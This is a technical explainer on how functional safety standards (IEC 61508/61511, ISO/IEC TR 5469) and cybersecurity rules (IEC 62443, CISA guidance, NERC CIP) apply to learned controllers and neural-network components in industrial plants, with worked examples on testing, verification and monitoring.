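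A filter can get more credit only if it is outside the ordinary control system. Part 7 of IEC 61508 described a suitable design, called a safety bag, in 2000. It is an external monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification. It checks only whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are correct. The monitor needs the appropriate SIL, but the description doesn't require one for the main computer. The safety bag is the same as the decision module of the Simplex architecture, and this design is probably the most natural place in the standard for a learned controller.

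### What the standard says about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508's advice against AI in safety systems comes from an entry that covers less than people often say. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the correct ratings, with AI not recommended above SIL 1 and the standard neutral at SIL 1, but applies them to AI in general.

The entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is one row in part 3's table of techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. The neighbouring rows cover ways to keep a program working despite faults, including error-correcting codes, recovery blocks (which try a second version of a calculation if the first fails its check) and the safety bag. The row therefore concerns AI that repairs faults inside a safety system while it runs.

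Part 7 says AI could help with forecasting faults, correcting them, maintenance and supervision, because engineers "might" derive its rules directly from the specifications and check the rules against them. That describes an expert system, a program of explicit if-then rules, and the books and papers cited are from the 1980s, including one on designing expert systems. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such rules to check. The same passage also refers to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than correct it, since the correction may itself be wrong.

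The entry doesn't apply to a learned policy in the BPCS, because part 3 covers only safety-related software. It also doesn't clearly apply to a policy that performs a safety function itself, since choosing a valve position isn't fault correction. Where the entry does apply, a developer may still use the "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor.

German safety experts wrote in 2022 that IEC 61508 contains "no usable information" on dealing with AI, which fits this reading better than the blog's. Their assessment appears in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a body that represents workplace safety in standards work. The railway industry has a similar problem with its own software standard. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment with a reminder that a comparable table, which has its own row for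 AI and machine learning, is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools.

None of this makes a learned safety function easier to certify. A supplier who shows that the fault-correction entry doesn't apply still has to supply precise requirements and traceable code, and the assessment stops because these are missing.

### When the policy changes

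IEC 61511 requires written procedures for reviewing and approving any change to the safety instrumented system (SIS) except a like-for-like replacement. The 2003 edition also advises another functional safety assessment after a modification. A new version of a policy in the basic process control system (BPCS) doesn't change the SIS, so readers could easily conclude that no reassessment is needed.

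However, the same edition requires the risk assessment to record its assumptions, including probable demand rates, and the SIS specification to list the sources of demands and how often they occur. Retraining the controller can make both documents wrong even if no safety device changes. The owner should revisit the calculation whenever the control policy changes, even if the plant's rules let a technician retune a PID loop without paperwork.

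That is manageable with fixed versions, as at Yokkaichi, but not with the daily retraining at the chiller plants or Jiangsu's twice-weekly updates. If a hazardous plant changed its policy that often, its assessment would have to hold for every possible version. In practice, the assessment would have to rely on hard limits outside the policy and assume a high demand rate from the start.

### The third edition

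The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. On 1 June 2026, IEC registered the final draft of a new part 3 for approval. Voting on parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists the new edition as in development, so assessors continue to use the 2010 edition.

The new part 1 clarifies in its scope how the standard treats security, human factors and AI, which it classes as a software technology. Its requirements on these subjects apply only when engineers analyse hazards and risks, and for everything else the draft refers readers to outside guidance. That guidance presumably includes ISO/IEC's TS 22440 series on AI in safety functions, which is taking longer than first expected, according to a talk abstract from the certification company exida. The draft's coverage of AI is still slightly more than the German experts expected in 2022, when they wrote that there were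 no plans to cover AI in the revision.

IEC (2026) lists ten significant changes to part 3, and the fault-correction entry isn't among them. One of the changes adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after modifying software to check that it still works. Engineers can often work out which functions a modification to ordinary software could affect. But retraining can alter every parameter in a neural network, so a developer would have little basis for repeating only some of the tests.

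Another change gives "data driven systems" their own annex. In the 2010 edition, the term refers to software whose behaviour engineers set through configuration data, such as a table of trip limits, and not to machine learning. An engineer chose each of those values for a reason and can justify it to an assessor, which nobody can do for the parameters of a learned policy.

Any effect on process plants will come later, because they work to IEC 61511. IEC (2026) sells all parts of that standard in a bundle dated June 2026, but Lundteigen's text, updated in July, still uses the 2016 edition of part 1. That edition contains both the 10⁻⁵ rule and the limit of 10 on the risk reduction credited to the control system.

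## Certifying a learned component inside a safety function

An uncertified policy can run a hazardous plant because a separate safety function acts when the policy fails. But some learned components are part of the safety function, such as a neural network that detects flames from infrared readings. If that network misses a fire, the safety function fails, so an assessor has to evaluate the network.

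The main international guidance on using AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. One is by *technology class*, which depends on how well engineers can assess the component. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can find additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

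The class depends on more than the type of algorithm. A linear formula is Class I if an engineer set its coefficients by hand, even if the supplier sells it as AI. One product can also contain components of different classes. The library that multiplies a neural network's matrices is ordinary software and belongs in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The *usage level* depends on what the AI does:

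| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to decide automatically | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known route |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to decide automatically (diagnostics, for example) | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known route |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known route |
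| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known route |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known route |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Thirteen of the eighteen combinations of class and level have a route to approval. A Class III component is acceptable only at level D, where separation keeps it from affecting safety. Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning after it goes into use.

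Level C affects the learned policies that run plants today. TR 5469's example of this level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which a policy in the basic process control system (BPCS) can easily do. IEC 61511 lets such a policy run uncertified and change at any time. Under TR 5469, its owner would have to freeze it and find suitable methods for assessing it. The stricter treatment seems right because retraining can change the demand rate.

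### An optimiser, an alarm and a shutdown

The worked examples in TR 5469 are a car and a warehouse robot, but its definitions can also be applied to process equipment:

| Component | Usage level | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling optimiser that fixed limits keep from affecting any safety function | D | Any class is acceptable, and the policy may keep learning |
| Cooling optimiser whose setpoints change how often a chiller's safety cut-out trips | C | Class I or II, frozen |
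| Learned gas-leak alarm that the risk calculation ignores | C | Class I or II, frozen |
| Learned gas-leak alarm that the risk calculation relies on | A2, arguably A1 | Class I or II, frozen |
| Learned shutdown that closes a fuel valve | A1 | Class I or II, frozen |

The optimiser's level depends on the plant around it, so a supplier can't state that level on a data sheet. The same software might be level D in one building and level C in another.

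The alarm that the risk calculation relies on is harder to classify, but an owner who relies on it should probably treat it as level A1. An operator decides what to do when the alarm sounds, which suggests A2, but the operator can only overrule false alarms. If the network misses a leak, the operator has nothing to judge, and the network's output is in effect the final decision.

### Three stages instead of one specification

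Because an assessor can't trace a learned component back to a written specification, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, turning the data and human knowledge into a model, and using the model to process new inputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties the component needs, find methods to demonstrate them, and set criteria for passing. They then combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

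In the warehouse example, a neural network estimates distances from camera images, and the robot stops if something is too close. The network's required properties include still working when the warehouse looks different from the training images and producing output that engineers can verify. Verification means defining a correct answer for a given image and choosing the range of images to test. The example places the network at level A1 and in Class II, because methods exist for each property.

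It doesn't include any pass marks, though. One suggested way to decide when verification is complete is to use "predetermined stopping criteria", but it doesn't specify what they should be. A component is therefore in Class II if engineers consider the available methods good enough, which is the same judgement the assessor has to make.

The three stages don't suit reinforcement learning well. A policy's training data often come from a simulator, so engineers have to validate the simulator too. The Darmstadt simulation, for example, overestimated how well the policy would perform on the real network. Every controller also changes the situation it is measuring, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that the three-stage diagram leaves out feedback loops in which AI does this.

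Testers also need to know the right answer to each test. People can check whether a photograph contains a person, but there may be no agreed best position for a valve at a given moment. TR 5469 lists reinforcement learning among the cases where such answers are hard to obtain. It suggests comparing the system with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that the risks no longer depend on the learned part. The second option moves the learned part to level C, which amounts to keeping the policy out of the safety function.

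### From guidance to requirements

The certification company Nemko points out that technical reports are informative, not binding. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so an assessor can't fail a product for departing from it.

ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Their documents use "shall" for requirements, which an assessor can check, and words such as "should" for guidance. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 as intended for use with an applicable functional safety standard, so it would add to IEC 61508 rather than replace it. A plant owner has to follow it only if a contract, a regulator or another standard calls for it.

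The original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems* from BSI, the British standards body, argued that gaps in the existing standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. ISO and IEC first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a new one. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

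Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026. This is the latest recorded step, and the document is still some way from publication. The certification company exida has raised the more basic question of whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are still to be discovered.

In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for exida, O'Brien (2025) expected the next edition of IEC 61508 to turn TR 5469 into requirements. But the AI requirements in the final draft cover only the hazard and risk analysis, so most of the detail will have to come from TS 22440.

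The car industry already has requirements for AI in ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification, but according to O'Brien, companies still haven't agreed on how to show that they have reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level. Process plants would probably have the same problem even if TS 22440 were published. Machinery is further behind, as ISO's report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2021) expressly excludes safety systems with AI.

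### A shutdown network with two neurons

A tiny network is enough to show where the usual software evidence runs out. It should close a vessel's inlet valve whenever the pressure $p$ is above 7 bar:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,p-6), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,p-9), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 1$$

The valve closes if $y$ is positive. At 5 bar, $y$ is −1 and the valve correctly stays open, and at 9.5 bar, $y$ is 1.5 and it correctly closes. But at 12 bar, $y$ is −1 again and the valve stays open, because the network closes it only between 7 and 11 bar. Training could produce such a network if the data contained no pressures above 10 bar.

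**Code coverage** measures how much of a program the tests have run. The two tests at 5 and 9.5 bar both pass, and they achieve full coverage because they run every line and switch each neuron both off and on. The fault is in the parameters, where a coverage tool can't detect it. O'Brien lists seven software checks that don't carry over directly to typical AI models, including code coverage, unit testing and tracing requirements to their implementation. Testing the whole component from outside still works.

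An annex of TR 5469 marks many of IEC 61508's techniques as applicable to AI, but it is about Class I elements, such as the libraries that run a network. The annex says that structural coverage can also apply to the code that describes a model, but that this code expresses less than ordinary code and that the range of possible inputs can be difficult to cover.

The network's fault at 12 bar is obvious only because the network's specification fits on one line. With a specification that simple, an engineer would use a pressure switch instead. Engineers turn to machine learning when they can't write the rule down. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian, which requires someone to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The training data take the place of the missing specification. Adding data to deal with one hazard can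 also change the network's response to others.

**Formal verification** proves that a statement holds for every input in a range, for example that the network closes the valve at every pressure from 8 to 10 bar. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Here $h_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, which gives a range of −1 to 3 for $y$. This range is too wide to prove the statement, because its lower end combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which never occur together.

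An exact method splits the problem at 9 bar, where $h_2$ switches on. From 8 to 9 bar, $y = p - 7$, and from 9 to 10 bar, $y = 11 - p$. In both cases $y$ is at least 1, so the statement is true.

Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can give up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verification software can rule out many cases early, but exact proofs of this kind are still infeasible for large networks. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, formal verification is possible to some extent but "hardly possible for the whole AI system". Dividing a network into modules can make the calculation feasible.

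A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves, and the one above doesn't cover 12 bar. Without a specification, engineers can still prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. But the network's wrong answer at 12 bar is also robust, because it keeps the valve open for any change of less than 1 bar. Verifying a learned policy is harder still, since each action affects the next measurement and the proof needs an accurate model of the plant.

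### How much testing is enough

If engineers can't inspect a network's logic, they can try to show by testing that it rarely fails. The calculation is the same as for a controller's demand rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below $r$ per hour takes about $3/r$ hours of testing without a dangerous failure, which is about 34 years at the SIL 1 limit for a function that operates continuously. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 54 years.

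An 840-hour run like the first one at Yokkaichi supports only a claim that the dangerous failure rate is below about $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour. Even a policy with a true rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, a hundred times the SIL 1 limit, would have a 43% chance of finishing the run without a dangerous failure.

Retraining produces a new policy and resets the count of hours. A policy that engineers retrain every week never collects more than 168 hours, which supports a dangerous failure rate of about $1.8 \times 10^{-2}$ per hour, or one every 56 hours. The developer would need separate evidence that the new policy resembles the old one before carrying any hours over.

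A shutdown function that acts only in an emergency has an easier test, because what matters is how often it fails when a demand arrives. If the probability of failure on demand is $p_f$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p_f)^n$. For 95% confidence this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives the number of demands the function has to pass:

| SIL | Failure-free operation, continuous function | Failure-free demands, emergency function |
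| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34 years | 29 |
| 2 | 342 years | 299 |
| 3 | 3,420 years | 2,995 |
| 4 | 34,200 years | 29,956 |

These are the minimum amounts for each level at 95% confidence, and they exclude hardware faults. A laboratory can light 299 test fires in front of a flame detector, but it can't run a control policy for 342 years. A learned detector is therefore a much more realistic candidate for certification than a learned policy that must continuously keep a plant safe.

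The tests have to resemble the real demands, however. Almost 300 recordings of the same burner count for little more than one. O'Brien gives a formula for carrying test results over to a new setting $O$:

$$\lambda_O = \sum_{x \in O} \lambda(x)\,p_O(x)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is how often the network fails in condition $x$, and $p_O(x)$ is how common that condition is. A flame detector might miss 0.1% of fires in clear air and 20% in thick steam. If 1% of the test fires involve steam, it misses 0.3% overall, which is within the SIL 2 band. At a plant where 10% of fires would involve steam, the same detector misses 2.1%, which is only SIL 1.

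TR 5469 suggests testing rare but serious conditions, such as steam, more often than they occur. This gives a better estimate for each condition, but engineers must then weight the results by how common that condition is at their site. The method can't help with conditions that nobody thought to include in the tests.

### Making a case from partial evidence

Supporters of learned safety functions reply that no single kind of evidence has to be sufficient on its own. A *safety case*, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

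For a learned fuel shutdown, one claim might be that the training and test data cover every hazard in the risk analysis. TR 5469 breaks this down into four checks. Every hazardous scenario needs data, including data for its reasonable variations. Each variation needs enough examples, and they must be diverse enough. The network's output must also stay stable when the inputs vary in ways a person would consider unimportant. Other claims could cover the hardware, the software library and what happens when a sensor fails.

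A safety case shows an assessor exactly where the argument is weak, which is more useful than a single accuracy score, but it doesn't supply missing evidence. If the top claim is a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and the only direct support is 840 hours of operation, the other claims have to close a gap of more than a factor of 300. There is no accepted method for deciding how much credit to give good training data in closing that gap.

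Pooling experience from many sites can shorten the time needed to gather evidence for a mass-produced detector with a frozen network, but not for policies that engineers train separately for each plant. If all the sites have clear air, their combined record provides no evidence of how the detector performs in steam. Sites also have to notice and report failures, because a detector that misses a small fire will appear to have a clean record if the fire burns out unseen.

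Restricting the operating range can deal with gaps in the training data. For the two-neuron network, a pressure switch that closes the valve above 10 bar would remove the dangerous behaviour at 12 bar. Limits are harder to set for many inputs. The training data may include temperatures from 20 to 80 °C and pressures from 1 to 10 bar, but no case of low temperature together with high pressure. Each reading can then be within its range even though the network was not trained on the combination. TR 5469 warns that simple boundaries are unlikely to detect such gaps and suggests anomaly detection, which may itself use machine learning.

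Engineers can also put a verified monitor around an unverified network, as in the Simplex architecture. In TR 5469's terms, this moves the network from level A1 to level C. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to let industrial robots use AI-based control safely.

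This is the most convincing of the replies for a learned policy, because engineers can often define unsafe temperatures or pressures without knowing the best way to run the plant. However, according to TR 5469, limits that are too simple can restrict a network so much that it just copies the limiter. The approach also doesn't work for a flame detector unless the monitor can recognise a fire some other way.

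A second network could check the first. If two detectors each miss 1% of fires and their errors are independent, both miss 0.01% of fires. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, they both miss about 0.11%, eleven times as many. TR 5469 recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware to make shared errors less likely. Engineers would still have to measure how often the two networks fail together, which requires a very large test when such failures are rare.

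### Learned components that already have certificates

At least one product with a neural network in a safety function carries a SIL rating. The FL4000H is a flame detector for refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms. It samples several infrared wavelengths, and a neural network uses the timing and frequency of the signals to distinguish flames from sources such as arc welding. The result goes to relays and alarms. General Monitors' brochure *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2024, with text from 2017) describes the detector as "SIL 3 Suitable, FM Certified to IEC 61508" (FM is a certification body).

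A neural network can be part of a SIL-rated device, and the technology isn't new. New Equipment Digest's *Innovative Multi-Spectral IR Flame Detector With Neural Network Technology* (2006) announced an earlier model, the FL4000, whose neural network replaced conditions that an expert had fixed by hand.

"Suitable" means only that an owner may use the detector in a SIL 3 function. The owner still has to show that the complete function, including the logic and the valve, reaches that level. General Monitors doesn't explain in the brochure how FM assessed the network. Assessors usually analyse hardware with numbers and software by judging its quality, a convention O'Brien describes for the car industry. If FM did the same, the SIL 3 rating includes no figure for how often the network misses a fire.

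Every two minutes, the detector also checks its circuits and whether its window is clean, but this check wouldn't reveal a flame that the network classifies wrongly.

A second certificate gives more direct evidence about the network. According to Process Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry*, the Building Research Establishment, a British testing organisation, certified the detector to EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors. That standard covers how well the product performs as a detector, whatever algorithm is inside. The result still applies only to the kinds of fire in the tests. MSA Safety's *FL4000H Multi-spectrum IR Flame Detector*, a page from General Monitors' parent company, lists alcohol, petrol, jet fuel and other hydrocarbons as typical fires. A plant that handles hydrogen would need separate evidence.

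The flame detector is easier to certify than a learned control policy. Its output is a single yes or no based on a few signals, and testers can check it by lighting a fire. That output doesn't affect the next reading until the alarm has triggered a response. The maker can also sell the same frozen network to every customer.

In August 2026, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. The certificate covers the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. Such a certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures for developing AI, but it doesn't certify any network the company builds. In *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, Juergens (2026) reports that TÜV's AI Lab still has to work out how to recognise an AI system that people can trust.

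There appears to be no public SIL certificate for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A supplier who claims to have one should be able to produce it, and the certificate would show whether it covers the policy, the monitor around the policy, or only the hardware the policy runs on.

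## IEC 62443 and cybersecurity rules for AI in control systems

Cybersecurity engineers have to plan for deliberate attacks as well as the broken equipment and faulty designs that functional safety engineers plan for. A learned policy gives attackers new targets, including the file of trained parameters, the stored training data and, in many designs, a connection to a supplier's cloud.

IEC 62443, which IEC develops with the International Society of Automation (ISA), is the main international standard for protecting control systems. It is voluntary for owners unless a contract, regulator or law requires it. EU cybersecurity law places additional duties on product makers. Companies that run North America's high-voltage grid must follow a separate set of rules called CIP.

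### Zones, conduits and security levels

An owner first divides the control system into *zones*, groups of equipment with similar security needs. A *conduit* is a communication path between zones. For example, a boiler controller and an office network belong in different zones, and engineers concentrate their defences on the conduit between them.

The owner then gives each zone and conduit a target security level, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand:

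| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Accidental misuse and untargeted malware |
| 2 | A deliberate attack by someone with simple tools, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack by someone with moderate resources who knows control systems |
| 4 | A sophisticated attack by someone with extensive resources and strong motivation |

IEC 62443 security levels share only their numbering with safety integrity levels. They describe the attacker a system is meant to withstand rather than a probability of failure, because an attacker chooses when to act and adapts to the defences.

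Part 3-3 of the standard lists what a system must be able to do at each level, and part 3-2 links the owner's targets to that list (ISA, 2020). Components have their own ratings, called capability levels. PLCnext's *Security levels*, from an industrial controller's manual, advises choosing components whose capability matches the target. An owner can also set different targets for different kinds of protection, such as a high one for integrity and a lower one for confidentiality.

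IEC 62443 divides security work among several parties. According to ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a white paper from an industry alliance, the owner assesses the risk, divides the system into zones and sets security targets. An integrator builds a system that meets those targets, and product suppliers develop and support the components. Part 2-4 covers service providers, who help with integration and maintenance.

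With a learned policy, one company may be supplier, integrator and service provider at once. The owner also takes on an unfamiliar role, because the plant's data are used to build the product.

### Zones for a cloud-hosted cooling policy

Suppose a policy runs in a supplier's cloud, reads a building's sensors every five minutes and returns setpoints, much as Google's controller does. The owner could divide the system like this. The target levels are illustrative, since a real owner would derive them from a risk assessment.

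| Zone | Contents | Connected to | Target level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Stored plant data, simulator, training software | Cloud control | 3 |
| Cloud control | The policy and the program that runs it | Training, gateway | 3 |
| Gateway | A computer at the edge of the plant that sends readings out and checks incoming setpoints | Cloud control, plant control | 3 |
| Plant control | Supervisory software, operator screens, PLCs, fallback controller | Gateway | 2 |
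| Safety | The chillers' own safety cut-outs | Nothing outside the chillers | 3 |

The conduit from training to cloud control is easier to overlook than the one that carries setpoints into the plant. It might carry only one file a month, but that file determines every setpoint until the next one arrives. The training zone therefore needs the same target security level as the zone that runs the policy, even though the old sensor readings it stores look harmless.

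In December 2025, IEC published part 1-6 of the standard, on the industrial internet of things, according to *IEC 62443*, an article by the security consultancy SEQRED. Part 1-6 covers plant equipment that depends on online services, so it is a natural starting point for a design like this one.

### Requirements that apply cleanly

Most of IEC 62443 applies to a learned policy because it concerns who may send a command and how the command is transmitted, regardless of how a program computed it.

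Under the access rules, the policy gets its own account. At the Trane chiller plants, for example, that account would need permission to write only the policy's twelve outputs. Encryption and digital signatures let the gateway confirm that a setpoint came from the policy's program and that nobody altered it in transit. Part 3-3 also requires a system to be able to put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. A fallback controller can do this.

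Existing logging requirements also apply to AI, and CISA advises giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from those of people and other machines. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the policy, an operator or the fallback controller raised a water temperature. For a learned policy, the log should also contain the version number and the readings the policy received, so that engineers can reproduce a decision by feeding the same readings to the same frozen version.

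### Requirements that don't

Integrity rules protect training data less well than they protect commands. A signature shows that nobody changed a reading after the sensor sent it, but not that the reading was accurate. In the Indiana house trial, the log could include a command that the thermostat had never received, though no attacker was involved. An attacker could deliberately cause the same kind of error, and the effect might appear only weeks later, in a trained policy with a valid signature.

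A plant's exposure to corrupted training data depends on how often its policy retrains. A policy frozen after training cannot learn from readings corrupted later. The policies at Trane's plants retrained every day, which made the sensors and the data archive part of the control system in a way that an archive's designers would not have expected.

It is also unclear what kind of product a trained policy is. Part 4-1 sets rules for developing products securely, and part 4-2 sets technical requirements for components such as software applications and embedded devices. The program that runs the policy is clearly a software application, and an assessor can check its passwords, encryption and the way its developers write code. The policy itself is a file of numbers, so an assessor can't check it against secure-coding rules.

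A genuine certificate for the program could therefore cover none of the policy's behaviour. CISA suggests that owners ask vendors for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and for details of any AI model's supply chain, such as where the vendor hosts the model. An owner could at least learn from this which policy is running. A useful list for a learned policy would also identify the training data and the simulator.

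Retraining is also hard to fit into IEC 62443. Part 2-3 describes a format for suppliers and owners to exchange information about security patches, and IEC notes that the format may also suit updates unrelated to security. A retrained policy can have a version number, a date and a signature like any patch, but the supplier can't write the statement of changes that ordinarily comes with one.

CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, but also validating them in simulation before deployment. An owner can do both by treating every retraining as a change that must pass a fixed set of tests, such as the checks of engineering relationships that Luo and colleagues used. This is realistic for monthly retraining. With daily retraining, the tests would have to run automatically, and the owner would be approving the tests instead of each new policy.

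### Setpoints from the right sender with the wrong effect

A correctly signed setpoint within its permitted range can still be harmful. The request for 30% fan speed, for example, could pass all six steps of NAMUR's procedure. IEC 62443 has the same gap. Part 3-3 requires systems to validate the syntax and content of process inputs, but it doesn't specify which setpoints are harmful on a hot afternoon, because that depends on the plant.

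The gateway can't distinguish a bad setpoint sent by an intruder in the supplier's cloud from one the policy produced in error. A safety filter at the plant would block both, provided the intruder can't also change the filter. This is a good reason to keep the filter in the plant control zone or the gateway, under the owner's control, rather than in the cloud with the policy.

Anomaly detection, which CISA also recommends, is a weaker defence against rare events. The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones, and for a fast controller the comparison is discouraging. The chance that a setpoint is harmful, given that a monitor has flagged it, is

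$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

where $h$ is the share of setpoints that are harmful, $d$ is the share of harmful ones the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake.

A policy that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose ten of them are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 1,060 alarms a year, of which nine would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless decisions.

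False alarms matter less if the response causes little disruption. If an alarm makes the plant return to its conventional controller for an hour, three false alarms a day waste some energy. But if each one calls an operator to investigate, the operator will soon stop taking them seriously.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The agencies' guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is the most direct official advice on AI in control systems, but it isn't binding. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

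Under the second principle, owners should ask whether an established technology would meet the need before they choose a more complex one. Some of the projects described earlier might have failed this test. At the Darmstadt heating network, for example, the existing rules were cheaper to run than the learned policy and kept the water warmer.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access to the control network. This suits an advisory tool well. NSA (2025), a partner agency's summary of the guidance, recommends the design "where appropriate". The qualification is necessary because a strictly one-way link would stop a reinforcement learning policy from sending setpoints back to the plant.

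One compromise is for the gateway to open each connection itself, send the readings, collect the new setpoints and disconnect. No outside computer can then start a connection into the plant, but the reply can still contain harmful setpoints, so the gateway has to check them.

Many plants would do better to run a frozen policy on site and send data out only for training. Inbound traffic then falls from 288 sets of setpoints a day to perhaps one policy file a month, which engineers can test before installing. The policy can also keep controlling the cooling if the internet connection fails. CISA advises owners to ask vendors whether their products can work without continuous cloud access. The supplier can no longer update the policy whenever it likes, which cautious owners may prefer.

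The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance requirements, but they don't suggest values. A safety threshold for cooling is fairly easy to choose. It could be two consecutive readings above the water-temperature limit. A performance threshold is harder to choose because the plant can't run both controllers at once, so nobody knows how much energy the other one would have used. Alternating between the controllers, as in the Trane trials, would let owners compare their energy use.

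On certification, the guidance warns that AI systems "may not meet the rigorous safety standards" that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing. CISA lists three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but tells owners to check whether such standards apply to their plants. It also leaves open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

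### A person in the loop every five minutes

CISA's advice to limit active control "without a human in the loop" is difficult to apply to the controllers that already run cooling plants. If an operator had to approve each decision, the workload would depend on how often the policy acts:

| Time between decisions | Example | Decisions per day | Operator time at one minute each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
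| 1 hour | The Indiana house | 24 | 24 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Google's cooling plants, Trane's chiller plants | 288 | 4.8 hours |
| 3 minutes | The Darmstadt heating network | 480 | 8 hours |
| 30 seconds | Google's server floor | 2,880 | 48 hours |

If a controller makes a change every five minutes, one person could approve each change, but doing so would take more than half of a shift, and someone who approves 288 similar changes a day isn't examining them. If it makes a change every 30 seconds, one person can't approve them all. A strict reading of the advice would therefore turn most learned controllers back into systems that only make recommendations. Google's operators had already found such a system too laborious.

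The guidance can also be read less strictly. Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to set the points at which a person intervenes. In its summary, NSA calls for a human in the loop only for "critical decisions". A half-degree change in water temperature within owner-approved limits is hardly critical, but starting the last available chiller or installing a retrained policy might be.

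If 1% of five-minute decisions reached such a threshold, the operator would have about three a day to consider. The fallback controller should take over at once, and the operator can decide later whether to let the policy resume.

This reading suits a slow cooling plant much better than a grid, which may have no harmless fallback. The agencies give little guidance on where to set the limit. Their two worked examples, one on assessing a project and one on monitoring it, both concern predictive maintenance, where the AI only makes recommendations.

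### Change control under the CIP rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory in the United States after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards appear to contain no requirements specific to AI, so a learned policy falls under the same rules as any other software.

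The rules apply to devices that could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes if they failed or someone misused them. A policy that sends voltage setpoints to generators every five minutes would meet that test, while a program that plans tomorrow's battery charging might not. Owners sort their systems into high, medium and low impact. Most are low impact and face fewer requirements, as FERC noted in its order on the standard for low-impact systems. The rules largely exclude local distribution grids.

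For high- and medium-impact systems, CIP-010 requires the owner to keep a *baseline*, a record of how each system is configured. MRO, one of NERC's six regional partners, lists custom software, open network ports and security patches among the things to record in its guidance on an earlier version of the standard. The owner must authorise and document any departure from the baseline, and then has 30 days to update the record, according to the rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3*.

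Whether retraining counts as a departure depends on how the owner classifies the policy's parameters. If they are part of the custom software, a policy that engineers update twice a week, like the one in Jiangsu, would need about 104 authorisations a year, and it could go through eight or nine versions before the first baseline update was due. If the parameters are only data that the software reads, the owner could replace the whole policy without changing the baseline.

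The first reading is safer, but even then the rule doesn't check how well a policy controls the grid. The stated aim of NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the newest version, is to prevent and detect "unauthorized changes". A retrained policy that handles voltage worse than its predecessor is an authorised change, and checking that passwords and firewalls still work after the update won't reveal the problem.

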